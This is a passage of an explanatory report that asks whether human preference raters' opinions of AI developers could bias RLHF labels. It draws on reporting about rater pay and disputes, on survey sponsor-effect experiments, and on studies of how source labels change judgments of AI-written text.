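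Surveillance is another grievance. On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that Scale's Outlier platform, which has more than 900,000 workers, tracks them invasively and requires biometric identity checks before they can earn money. The complaints describe up to 19 trackers and recordings of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to an account of Reuters' reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Scale says it discloses its practices and that they require contributors' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). These are allegations in a legal dispute, and they concern the vendor. If they are accurate, though, Scale may have unusually detailed records of how carefully its raters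 read.

### Experts on high hourly rates

Some raters now earn far more than the few dollars an hour typically associated with the work. Malone (2026) found in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that vendors recruit lawyers, doctors and bankers at $100 an hour or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts the top rates at $150 or more.

Advertised hourly rates give a misleading idea of what contractors earn. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. That is an average of about $133 each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour. Most contractors probably work very little on a given day, and many probably earn far less than the advertised rates. Lindsay's job for Meta paid $21 an hour, and she was one of about 5,000 people on it.

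In November 2025 Mercor told Lindsay and thousands of others that their project was ending because of "scope changes". It then invited them to a new project, Nova, where identical work paid $16 an hour, 24% less than before. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed for the 2026 report said that demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on.

Projects can also end without warning. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to an essay featured by Longreads. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Someone who changes projects every couple of weeks has little time to form a view of a developer from the work. Any view they hold is more likely to come from the news, using the developer's products, or losing a job to those products.

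High pay also attracts professionals. A lawyer paid $100 an hour may be better at judging a legal answer than a generalist paid $15, and so less likely to fall back on a feeling about the company. But professionals probably follow technology news more closely, and may have firmer opinions of particular developers. Which effect matters more is an open question.

### Whom raters blame

The complaints in Dzieza's 2026 report are mostly about Mercor. Experienced professionals resent managers just out of college, one of whom answered a request for guidance with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes. They also resent software that logs their work to the second and can dock their pay for time it counts as unproductive. They fear "offboarding", Mercor's word for removing someone from a project.

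Many raters also worry about AI in general. In the CWA survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% to replace their own. Three-quarters were concerned about disinformation, and 54% about surveillance. Lindsay, who blames AI for the collapse of her design work, said she swallowed her "hatred and signed up". A video editor working for Mercor joked with friends about AI replacing workers, according to an interview relayed by Futurism.

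These accounts weaken the idea that people who object to AI stay away from the work. Some do it because they need the money, and a few because they object. One rater, who wrote *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (The Spinoff, 2025), was horrified and fascinated by the technology and applied out of a "know-your-enemy impulse". Other raters are enthusiasts, such as Victor, who took up the work because he hopes AI will bring a fully automated future in which nobody has to have a job. Disliking a particular developer might still keep people away from its projects, but only if they know which projects those are.

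Opinions of a particular developer are much harder to find in this material, though there are hints. Katya, a writer who joined Mercor, said that her job was gone "because of ChatGPT". Chris, who worked in reality television, lost a regular assignment and later learned that the company was drafting the episodes with ChatGPT. Both have a personal reason to resent OpenAI, but they may not think about OpenAI at all, since many people say "ChatGPT" when they mean AI in general. On Katya's first project, nobody told her whose model she was training, so even if she strongly resented OpenAI, she would not have known whether the model was OpenAI's unless she recognized its style.

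The clearest grounds for a view of one developer come from disputes in which raters know the client. Silva describes several:

- US raters who were training the Google model now called Gemini, through the vendor Appen, won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after organizing with the Alphabet Workers Union. A year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract. It said the reason was efficiency.
- Workers at another vendor, GlobalLogic, who were also improving Gemini, lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions, according to media reports from September 2025.
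- In January 2026, workers in Dublin who do AI training and other services for Meta through the vendor Covalen went on strike for union recognition and better wages.

In each of these cases, workers could reasonably hold the developer responsible as well as the vendor. A single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, which gives it a lot of influence over pay. Google and Meta have argued in court that the vendors are the responsible employers, and a worker who has just lost a job might resent that argument.

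The distinction between vendor and developer is especially blurred at Scale AI, now that Meta owns 49% of it. Scale told SOMO that it remains independent and that nothing links Meta's investment to contributors' earnings. But a rater who is angry with Scale might now be angry with Meta too, and that anger could bias their ratings if they worked for another developer on a project that compared its answers with Meta's. Similarly, the raters who lost Google's work at Appen could join a new vendor and let their resentment affect how they judge Google's answers there. Both examples are hypothetical, and both require the rater to recognize or guess which developer's model produced each answer.

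### How funding and recruitment shape the findings

Almost everyone who has studied this workforce has an interest in the outcome. A union that wants to represent the workers helped run the US survey. Most of the people who wrote the study by Pidoux and colleagues belong to the African Content Moderators Union. SOMO called on regulators to block Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI, and noyb is asking them to fine Scale. Scale AI itself commissioned the consultancy Oxford Economics, whose findings were favourable. These interests affect who answers and what they choose to mention, though they don't show that anybody's figures are false.

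Take the 52% of US respondents who thought they were training AI to replace other people. In a random sample of 160, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. That margin covers chance alone. People who are worried or angry are more likely to take part in a union's survey, partly because they are more likely to be in touch with the union. If workers who held this belief were twice as likely to respond as those who didn't, a true share of 35% would show up as 52%:

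(0.35 × 2) / (0.35 × 2 + 0.65) = 52%

A vendor's survey can err in the opposite direction. Suppose half of everyone who has ever worked on a platform is dissatisfied, and half of those dissatisfied workers have quit or been removed while everyone else has stayed. A survey of current workers would find that one in three is dissatisfied. Even an honest survey could therefore miss the people with the strongest complaints. Current workers may also hold back. Most of the people Dzieza interviewed in 2026 asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, and they are unlikely to be more candid in a questionnaire from the company that assigns their tasks.

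The vendor surveyed current workers, who are the only people who can affect new labels. In that respect, its sample is closer to what a developer needs than the union's, provided the workers answer truthfully. The union may get franker answers, but its respondents are less typical of the people now producing the data.

Fairwork, a project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, has less of an obvious stake. It draws on documents, worker interviews and surveys, and interviews with management. It has scored four of the 30 vendors that Silva identified, all below 5 out of 10. Scale AI objects that the evaluation is "overly subjective in key areas". Even if the scores are fair, they concern vendors and don't measure raters' views of developers.

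Surveys of raters would be more useful if they had separate questions about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, since a rater may like one and detest another. A poll of the general public with separate questions for each company would help a little. But raters include laid-off screenwriters and Kenyan graduates whose experience of these companies is unlike most people's, so their opinions could easily be more or less favorable than the public's.

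A good survey would also ask raters which developer they believe they are working for, how sure they are, and what they think of their vendor. This would give a rough idea of how many raters have opinions about the developer that could affect their labels, but it wouldn't show that anyone's labels had changed. The workers in these reports have good reasons for strong feelings, most often about the vendor, but none of the reports compares those feelings with the answers the workers chose.

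## What survey research found about the effect of a known sponsor

People who answer a survey usually know who is asking, because the invitation names a university, a company or a charity. Survey researchers have tested whether the name matters by sending the same questions to randomly chosen groups under different sponsors' names. Nobody seems to have run that experiment on people who rate AI answers for a living, so these survey experiments are the nearest substitute.

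A sponsor effect is a change in who answers a survey, or in what they answer, caused by the named or assumed sponsor. A sponsor can skew preference data by affecting who takes part, even if every label is sincere, or by affecting the answers of a typical group.

### Who takes part

Groves, Presser and colleagues (2012) ran the clearest experiment on participation, reported in *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias*. They mailed a survey to people whose level of support for the March of Dimes, an American charity, was already known. Some mailings named the charity as the sponsor and others named the University of Michigan. More people responded when the university was named, but supporters of the charity were more likely than others to respond under either name. Supporters were therefore overrepresented in both surveys, which biased the results on questions related to support.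 The bias was greater when the charity was named.

That last result is puzzling, because support raised participation to the same extent under both names. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. The usual formula for the bias in an average is

bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄

where p is a person's probability of responding, y is their answer and p̄ is the average response rate. Suppose half the people on the mailing list are supporters, and support adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a reply. If 50% of supporters and 40% of the others answer the university, supporters make up 55.6% of the replies. If 40% and 30% answer the charity, they make up 57.1%. The same 10 points count for more when fewer people reply. These rates are invented, though, and Groves and colleagues found that the strength of the link between support and nonresponse was a poor guide to the size of the bias, so other differences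 between people must have mattered too.

Leaving out the charity's name reduced the bias but didn't remove it, perhaps because people who support a charity are also more willing to fill in a stranger's questionnaire. Similarly, people who like AI may be more willing to sign up for rating work, whichever developer is behind the project. If so, using a codename for the client wouldn't make the workforce typical.

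Money probably weakens this kind of selection. *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment with contributors to the World Wildlife Fund. Some received a questionnaire supposedly about birds, and others received one supposedly about the design of indoor shopping malls. Those who returned the bird version were much more likely to report having gone bird-watching in the past year, presumably because keen bird-watchers were more likely to reply to it. Enclosing $2 reduced the difference. Raters are paid much more than $2, and some have said they dislike AI but need the work.

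Tourangeau and colleagues ran their own experiment with 3,000 members of two online panels, who sign up to receive survey invitations and earn small rewards. The members first rated twelve organizations, including three invented ones: a coalition of gun owners, a coalition for victims of gun violence, and a center for the study of crime. A month later, all were invited to a second, apparently unrelated survey, and the invitation named one of the three at random as its sponsor. The completion rate was 66.0% for the gun owners, 68.2% for the victims' group and 68.0% for the research center, differences that could easily be due to chance. People who liked their sponsor were not significantly more likely to take part than people who disliked it. The stated length of the survey did affect completion, which was 69.9% when the invitation promised five minutes and 65.4% when it said twenty.

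These panel members resemble raters more than a charity's supporters do. They answer surveys for a reward, often more than once a week, and the panel company sent the invitation, much as a vendor, not the developer, contacts raters. Tourangeau and colleagues suspect that people who get frequent requests learn to ignore details like the sponsor. However, panel members are unlikely to hold a serious grudge against a made-up organization, while raters who lost their jobs after a dispute with a real developer might well refuse its next project.

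Even if some critics stay away, the labels may not change much. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters mildly disliked a company and the rest were neutral, the company's answer won 44.1% of comparisons with an equally good one. If only 30% of the critics accept the project, compared with 40% of the neutral raters, critics make up 52.9% of the people doing the work and the company's answer wins 44.8% of the time. The labels become slightly fairer because the biased raters are more likely to decline. If the pool also contained admirers of the company, the loss of critics could leave admirers in the majority and tilt the labels in the company's favor.

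Paying reluctant people to take part may bring in less careful answers. In the early 1960s, Cannell and Fowler studied a survey about hospital stays and found that people who needed more follow-up before they would answer also reported their stays less accurately. According to Tourangeau and colleagues, Cannell and Fowler's explanation was that reluctant people put in less effort once persuaded. A wage that keeps critics in the workforce could therefore give a developer a more typical group of raters who do less careful work.

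### What people answer

A sponsor's name often makes little difference to the answers. *Should we worry about sponsorship-induced bias in online political science surveys?* (Leeper and Thorson, 2020) compared a university with a marketing firm. It checked for careless answers, signs that people were guessing what the researchers wanted, and answers that would make the respondent look good, and found no evidence that the sponsor affected response quality. But few people feel strongly about universities or marketing firms in general, so this wasn't a very demanding test.

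In *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014) ran three experiments in which they named a partisan sponsor to some people and not to others. In one of the three, they also varied who the sponsor was. They expected dramatic effects but found only minor ones. Since many people have intense feelings about politics, this is probably the best evidence that such feelings don't automatically affect people's answers.

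The effect can be larger when the sponsor gives people a practical reason to answer differently. An online survey in Mexico asked people aged 40 to 50 what they would pay for an unspecified product that slightly reduced their own risk of dying. About 3,600 people finished it, each randomly assigned to see one of seven sponsors' logos or no logo. People who saw the Environment Ministry's logo offered 22–25% less than those who saw logos of sponsors that weren't ministries. People who saw the Health Ministry's logo offered 13–17% less, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. The logos of two universities and a fictional development bank made no consistent difference.

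Respondents' trust in the ministries did not explain the gap. Respondents may have thought that a ministry could end up supplying the product, and named a low price to keep their own costs down. If so, the effect came from what they expected the sponsor to do with their answers, rather than from how much they liked the sponsor. A rater could reason in the same way. An advertising copywriter who thinks the model will take their work has a motive to mark down its best advertisements, whatever they think of the company.

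A sponsor's name can also change what people take a question to mean. Tourangeau and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Galesic and Tourangeau that asked about various situations at work. The survey named its sponsor as either Women Against Sexual Harassment or the neutral-sounding Work Environment Institute. People who thought the women's group was the sponsor rated every situation as more likely to be sexual harassment, even a co-worker's failure to share important information. The survey's title also differed between the two versions, so the sponsor's name may not explain the whole effect.

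This matters for preference labels because "better" is vague. A rater who believes the client is a cautious company may take it to mean "safer", while one who thinks the client sells programming tools may take it to mean "more technical". This can happen even if the raters neither like nor dislike the company. The developer may be pleased with the labels if the rater guesses correctly, but a wrong guess produces labels that reflect some other company's priorities.

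The gun survey comes closest to measuring the effect of an attitude toward the sponsor, because Tourangeau and colleagues had recorded each person's attitude in advance. Some questions appeared in both surveys, so they could count how many of a person's answers had moved in a pro-gun direction. The averages were:

| Liking for the named sponsor | Crime research center | Gun owners' group | Victims' group |
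|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Second quarter | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| Third quarter | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Highest quarter | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Among people who thought they were answering the gun owners' group, those who liked it most made the most pro-gun changes. Tourangeau and colleagues think these respondents were trying to help the group. If people generally behave this way, those who liked the victims' group most should have made the fewest pro-gun changes, but they did not. People who like a gun owners' group also differ from others in many other ways, and experimenters cannot randomly assign who likes it. The result is suggestive, but it would need to be repeated before anyone relied on it.

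The evidence that people reacted against a sponsor was weaker. Respondents who had shown little support for gun control in the first survey seemed to support it even less when the victims' group was the sponsor, but the test for this kind of polarization fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

People who disliked the sponsor were also more likely to give the same answer to every question in a grid, a sign of carelessness. But three other signs of carelessness (skipping questions, finishing very fast, and missing an instruction to tick a box) had no significant relation to people's views of the sponsor. A fourth sign, contradicting earlier answers, was least common among people with the strongest views, whether positive or negative. These results only weakly support the idea that resentment lowers β, the rater's attention to quality.

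### Answers meant to please the researcher

Researchers can test for demand effects by telling participants what they hope to find and checking whether the answers shift to match. Mummolo and Peterson ran a simple test of this kind, and *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) uses the same idea in a method for measuring demand effects.

In one of Mummolo and Peterson's tests, summarized by de Quidt and colleagues, participants chose between imaginary job candidates. The researchers told some participants that they expected candidates with white-sounding names to get more interviews, and told others that they expected candidates with African American names to get more. If participants wanted to please the researchers, the two groups should have leaned in opposite directions. The hints had modest effects in this test and in two similar studies about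 free speech and partisan news.

De Quidt and colleagues started from the problem that nobody can observe what a person would have done without any wish to please. Their solution was to push people deliberately in both directions. Ask one group to do more of something than they normally would and another group to do less, and the natural behavior should lie somewhere between the two:

average when pushed down ≤ natural average ≤ average when pushed up

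This method works if participants tend to comply with the researcher's request rather than defy it, and if that deliberate request influences them more than any accidental hint in an ordinary study would. The team tested it online with about 19,000 people, using eleven standard tasks such as sharing money, taking risks and doing dull work for pay.

Researchers told one group of people that they expected them to do more than usual, and another group that they expected them to do less. The difference between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it could have been chance. When the researchers used stronger wording that began "You will do us a favor if", the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 depending on the task.

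The effect of gaps of that size on labels can be roughly estimated by assuming that raters' leanings between two equally good answers follow a bell curve, and that what they think the client wants shifts the whole curve. With a gap of 0.13, raters would choose the cautious answer 52.6% of the time if they thought the client wanted caution, and 47.4% if they thought it wanted the opposite. With a gap of 0.6, the figures would be 61.8% and 38.2%. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the participants did quite different tasks.

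The mild push seems the closer comparison for raters, at least until a manager's feedback has made the client's tastes plain. The choice isn't obvious, because a project's guidelines may state what the client wants more bluntly than either push. But a rater who prefers cautious answers because the guidelines require them is following instructions. The demand effect is whatever the rater adds by guessing what the client wants, such as choosing a refusal when the guidelines would have allowed a helpful reply.

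In the dull-work task, the wish to please had about the same effect as a 20% rise in the money on offer. The participants were doing a one-off task for strangers, whereas raters can lose their income if the client is unhappy. Raters therefore have more reason to please, though they may also have more reason to defy. De Quidt and colleagues found strong evidence that people on average go along with what the researcher wants, but their participants had no particular cause to be angry with the people paying them.

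### Survey biases in labeling tasks

There is some direct evidence that labeling is open to the same kinds of bias as surveys. Beck (2025) argues in *Improving Annotation Quality* that the two are much alike, since in both a person looks at some material and picks from a fixed set of answers. Beck and colleagues then tested whether features that change survey answers also change labels.

In one experiment, a large group of people judged whether statements contained hate speech or offensive language. Some made both judgments on one screen, and others made them on two separate screens. Both the layout and the person's first language significantly affected the labels. In a follow-up, people became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Labels can therefore depend on factors unrelated to the content of the statements.

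Another of Beck's experiments is more relevant to raters' views of AI developers. Participants checked labels they believed an AI had produced and corrected the ones they thought were wrong. Those who reported more skepticism toward AI did this more accurately. Participants corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right value themselves.

This experiment measured an attitude and the quality of labeling in the same people, and such data are missing for raters' attitudes toward developers. However, the attitude was toward AI in general, and the task was to find errors in labels, not to choose between two answers. The result is also a reason not to assume that a rater who distrusts a developer produces worse labels. Such a rater may read the developer's answers more critically and catch mistakes that an admirer would miss. Skeptical people may also differ in other ways, such as knowing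 more about how AI fails.

### How raters differ from survey respondents

A survey respondent typically spends a few minutes on the survey and may never hear from the sponsor again, whereas raters can work on a developer's model for months, depend on the income, and judge the sponsor's own product. Not all of these differences make a sponsor effect more likely.

Raters who work for months have time to form an opinion of the developer, and perhaps also to stop thinking about it, as the panel members seem to have done with their sponsors. Raters who need the money find it harder to turn a project down, which should weaken any effect of their views on who takes part, but it also means that more people with grievances join the workforce. The surveys named their sponsor, but many raters never learn who the client is.

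Perhaps the most important difference is that raters judge the sponsor's own product, since none of these surveys asked for anything similar. The closest case is the gun survey, which asked about the sponsor's cause, and liking for the sponsor did seem to affect some responses. The March of Dimes bias also appeared on questions connected with support for the charity. If raters behave similarly, their views of a developer should affect their ratings most when an answer is about the company, its rivals or AI regulation, and very little when it is about an unrelated topic, such as how to cook rice.

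A survey usually records one answer at a time, so anything that pushes every answer in the same direction changes the result. When raters compare two responses from the same developer's models, their general view of that developer cancels out, but a changed idea of what "better" means still affects their choice. A rater who takes "better" to mean "safer", or who wants to please the client by favoring safety, will pick the safer response even if the same model wrote both. Because this kind of comparison is the usual production task, the experiments on interpretation and on pleasing the researcher may be more relevant than those on liking the sponsor.

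Finally, an effect that is minor in a survey may still matter in training data. In the gun survey, about 670 people answered under each sponsor's name. If 50% would say yes to a question under one name and 53% under another, a comparison of two groups that size would detect the difference only about one time in five. A survey researcher could reasonably ignore a gap that small, but in the earlier example, a 3-point shift in the labels more than tripled the odds of the favored answer after strong training.

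## How a named source changes judgments of AI answers

A rater who knows which company built a model may judge its answers differently for that reason alone. Most experiments on named sources compare labels that credit a text to a human with labels that credit it to an AI. A few concern the company behind a model, and these come closer to measuring how raters' views of a developer affect their judgments.

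### The halo effect

In the classic demonstration of the halo effect, which did not involve AI, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *The Halo Effect*) showed 118 University of Michigan students a short interview with a Belgian psychology instructor. Half the students saw him act friendly and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him act cold and distrustful. In the cold version, he said he allowed little discussion because there was "a time to be a student and a time to be a professor".

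Students who saw the friendly version liked him far more than those who saw the cold version (5.48 against 3.18 on an 8-point scale). Most of the first group also found his physical appearance appealing, while most of the second found it irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group and to very few in the second. To check whether he had simply smiled more when he was being friendly, Nisbett and Wilson played both interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both.

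The halo effect can be weak or strong. In the weak form, people use their overall impression to fill in what they don't know, as when someone assumes a politician they like is honest. In the strong form, the impression changes how people judge things they can see for themselves, like the instructor's face. A rater has the full text of each answer, so only the strong form could change how clear or polite an answer seems. But many raters can't check every fact, so the weak form could change how accurate an answer seems. If a legal answer cites a rule the rater has never heard of, for example, the rater may assume that a respected company's model got it right. That may be a sensible guess, but the label then reflects the company's reputation and adds no information about the answer.

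Nisbett and Wilson also describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall, in which male students rated an essay more highly when they believed an attractive woman had written it. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

The students in the 1977 experiment didn't notice the influence. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said it hadn't. They asked another 56 the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They had this backwards, since his manner was what differed between the two versions. Most students stuck to their denials when questioned further, some heatedly. A developer therefore can't rule out a halo effect by asking raters whether their opinion of the company affects their labels.

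### Human and AI labels on the same text

The basic test for this kind of effect is to keep the text the same and change only the source label, the statement of who or what produced it. If people choose between a human's text and an AI's text, the experimenter can show the pair with no labels, correct labels, or swapped labels. Because the texts are identical, any difference in people's choices between the correct and swapped versions is the effect of the labels.

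The following figures give the percentage of choices that went to the text an AI had actually written:

| Experiment | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrased paragraphs | 51.2 | 35.2 | 68.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, news summaries | 55.0 | 39.2 | 76.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasive writing | 51.1 | 36.3 | 68.4 |
| Haverals and Martin, literary style | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
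| Parshakov and colleagues, answers to questions | 71 | 67 | not tested |

The first three rows come from the experiment that most resembles paid rating. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 choices from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers earned 42 to 60 cents per comparison and typically took three or four minutes. The AI texts came from ChatGPT, Claude and Llama and were about as long as the human ones.

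Without labels, the workers only slightly preferred the AI texts and were poor at telling them from the human ones. In two of the three tasks, they identified the human text only about half the time. The same AI-written summaries were chosen 39.2% of the time when labeled as AI and 76.5% of the time when labeled as human. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for human labels as over 30%, but that is a relative increase. Correct labels raised the human text's share by 15 or 16 percentage points compared with no labels. Zhu and colleagues are also concerned that this prejudice could enter RLHF data.

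*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) found a smaller effect. Its human-written texts came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose which version better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. The share choosing GPT-4's version was 47.8% when it was labeled as AI-written and 61.5% when it was labeled as human-written, a difference of 13.7 points.

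Those labels named a celebrated author and a product as well as distinguishing human from machine. One said "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other said "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Some participants may have been deferring to Queneau, and others may have had views about GPT-4 or its developer. Haverals and Martin later tested more neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges, so their results don't measure how much of the labels' effect on people came from the names.

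One of the 30 styles suggests a limit to the halo. GPT-4's attempt at a lipogram, a text that avoids a certain letter, used the forbidden "e" nine times. Six of 33 people chose this version when it was labeled as Queneau's, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly. These numbers are small, but it makes sense that a label matters less when readers can check for themselves whether the text follows the rule.

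The last row of the table concerns ordinary questions such as "What is a black hole?" In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) paired a human answer to each of 25 questions from Quora and Stack Overflow with an AI model's answer. The 846 participants preferred the AI answers with or without labels. Correct labels raised the human answers' share only from 29% to 33%.

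That result is less certain than it looks in the paper. Parshakov and colleagues calculated their margins of error by grouping participants by gender, which gives too few groups for the method to be reliable. If every choice is treated as independent, the difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but small. It is unclear why labels mattered so much less here than on Mechanical Turk. The AI answers were clearly more popular to begin with, so fewer choices were close enough for a label to change. But the effect is also smaller on the Bradley-Terry scale, which adjusts for that.

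### The size of the effect on the Bradley-Terry scale

Let q be the advantage of the AI text when there are no labels, and let h be the advantage that a human label gives over an AI label. If the two simply add up, then

log-odds of choosing the AI text with correct labels = q − h

log-odds of choosing the AI text with swapped labels = q + h

In the Queneau experiment, the log-odds of choosing GPT-4's version are −0.09 with correct labels and 0.47 with swapped ones. Solving the two equations gives h ≈ 0.28 and q ≈ 0.19. We can check this against the choices people made without labels, which should depend only on q. The predicted rate of choosing GPT-4's version is 54.7%, and the actual rate was 55.3%. For the Mechanical Turk workers, h is between 0.67 and 0.81. The prediction is less accurate for the news summaries they judged, where the predicted rate is 59% and the actual rate was 55%.

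For comparison, in the earlier example, where 60% of the workforce mildly dislike a company, the reward model learned a gap of 0.24. That example used invented attitudes, but a gap of that size is evidently plausible, at least when raters see a label and most of them share the prejudice.

### Trust in health answers

Labels also affect ratings of single answers, though perhaps less. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, asked 40 people without medical training to rate how much they trusted answers to health questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, and each kind appeared under both human and AI labels. Average trust was 3.80 under a human label and 3.67 under an AI label.

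The answers themselves affected ratings more than the labels did. Averaged across labels, GPT-4o's answers scored 3.85 and the professionals' scored 3.62. GPT-4o's answers also scored higher when both were labeled correctly (3.78 versus 3.67).

Sun and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. People looked at the label more when it said a human had written the answer, and at the answer more when it said an AI had. Suspicion may therefore have made them read more closely. This fits Beck's finding that people who were more skeptical of AI were better at correcting AI-generated labels. Distrust of a source can thus raise β, a rater's attention to quality, while lowering the rater's opinion of the answer.

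### From "AI" to a particular company

These experiments show that a source label can change the choices of people paid to compare texts. The effect sizes don't carry over to views of developers, mainly because an AI usually wrote both answers in a preference pair, so a prejudice against AI writing cancels out. That prejudice would matter if a developer mixed human-written answers into the pairs, but the raters' choices would then reflect attitudes to AI in general rather than to one company.

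People also seem to lean the same way, on average, when told whether a human or an AI wrote an answer. Their views of OpenAI or Google are probably more divided, and opposing views partly cancel out in the feedback data.

Production tasks also don't normally show the source, so raters may have to guess it. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants saw one advertisement by a person and one by an AI, without labels, and 58.4% correctly identified the AI's. Those who thought an ad was AI-made were less likely to prefer it. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since someone who finds an ad bland may conclude that a machine wrote it.

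Suppose raters are about that good at recognizing a company's answers. Each rater mildly dislikes the company (a = −0.4), always believes that exactly one of the two answers is the company's, and is right 58.4% of the time. If the answers are equally good, the company's real answer wins

0.584 × 40.1% + 0.416 × 59.9% = 48.3%

of the time, compared with 40.1% if the rater knew for certain. Poor guessing therefore protects the company's answers from most of the bias.

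Hiding the developer's name doesn't fully protect the reward model, because raters may still guess the developer, and their bias then applies to whatever feature prompted the guess. If raters take a cheerful opening line as a sign that an answer came from a company they dislike, answers with that line will still win only 40.1% of the time, whoever wrote them.

### Messages about ChatGPT and Sam Altman

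DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, come closer to changing people's view of a developer. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind over three rounds.

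Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read the same message and also learned about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden, next to a photo of Altman with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about Altman's $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of the two men together. All of these statements were true and the photos were real.

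ChatGPT persuaded people in every group. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among those who saw no message, by 0.93 among those who read about the training data, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The two political messages cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. The general warning about bias made almost no difference, so people weren't just reacting to any criticism of AI.

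Most of the 28% drop in persuasion occurred even without the information about Altman. Adding it reduced persuasion by only another 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. Both messages claimed that the model's training had tilted it against the reader's side. Someone who believes that has a reason to discount what ChatGPT says about economics, whatever they think of OpenAI. The experiment shows that a belief about a model's bias matters, but it provides little evidence about whether dislike of the developer adds anything.

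Two other findings fit poorly with simple dislike as an explanation. The messages had no clearly larger effect on strong partisans or on people with the most hostile views of the other party. And people who read the longer message wrote more and argued more, rather than dismissing ChatGPT or losing interest.

### A Chinese or an American chatbot

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced a chatbot to 403 Americans as either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Participants then debated the chatbot for three rounds, either on whether national security requires some government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against their initial view.

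Before the debate, participants scored the Chinese chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on what the researchers call human-like trust, which covers goodwill and integrity. Trust in the chatbot's competence was the same regardless of the company's nationality. After the debate, participants had moved about 10 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the company's nationality made no significant difference to how far they moved.

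Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't recall the chatbot's name and country, so this wasn't because people missed the label. Nor did participants vent feelings about the chatbot in the debate that they had kept out of their answers. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and these were spread about evenly between the two companies.

### How both results can be true

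The two persuasion experiments may not conflict. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the political messages shifted people's final beliefs by about 0.18 and 0.22 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues had enough participants to rule out only differences larger than about 0.28, so they could have missed effects as large as those in the first experiment. However, their statistical tests do favor no difference over some difference.

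If the results really differ, the most likely explanation is the content of the messages. The messages about ChatGPT gave people a reason to distrust what it would say on the subject they were about to discuss. Being told that a Chinese company made the AI is a reason to wonder about the company's motives, but it has no particular bearing on whether social media makes people stupid. Participants could therefore doubt the company's goodwill and still find the argument convincing.

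The companies in the second experiment were also invented, so nobody had any earlier experience with them. A rater who blames OpenAI for ending their writing career has a much more definite opinion than someone who has just read a paragraph about ZhengheAI.

### Persuasion is not a preference label

Persuasion changes what a person believes, which is different from choosing the better of two answers. A reader may find an answer about rent control clear and accurate but remain unconvinced, or be persuaded by one answer and still think another was better written.

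DiGiuseppe and Robison did ask people how persuasive ChatGPT had been, which is closer to a quality rating. Those who read the message about Altman gave scores 0.31 standard deviations lower than those who read nothing. If scores follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time, a random person who read nothing would give ChatGPT a higher score than a random person who read the message. But this is a rating of one chatbot, and the effect of a lower opinion of ChatGPT would mostly cancel out if ChatGPT wrote both answers in a pair.

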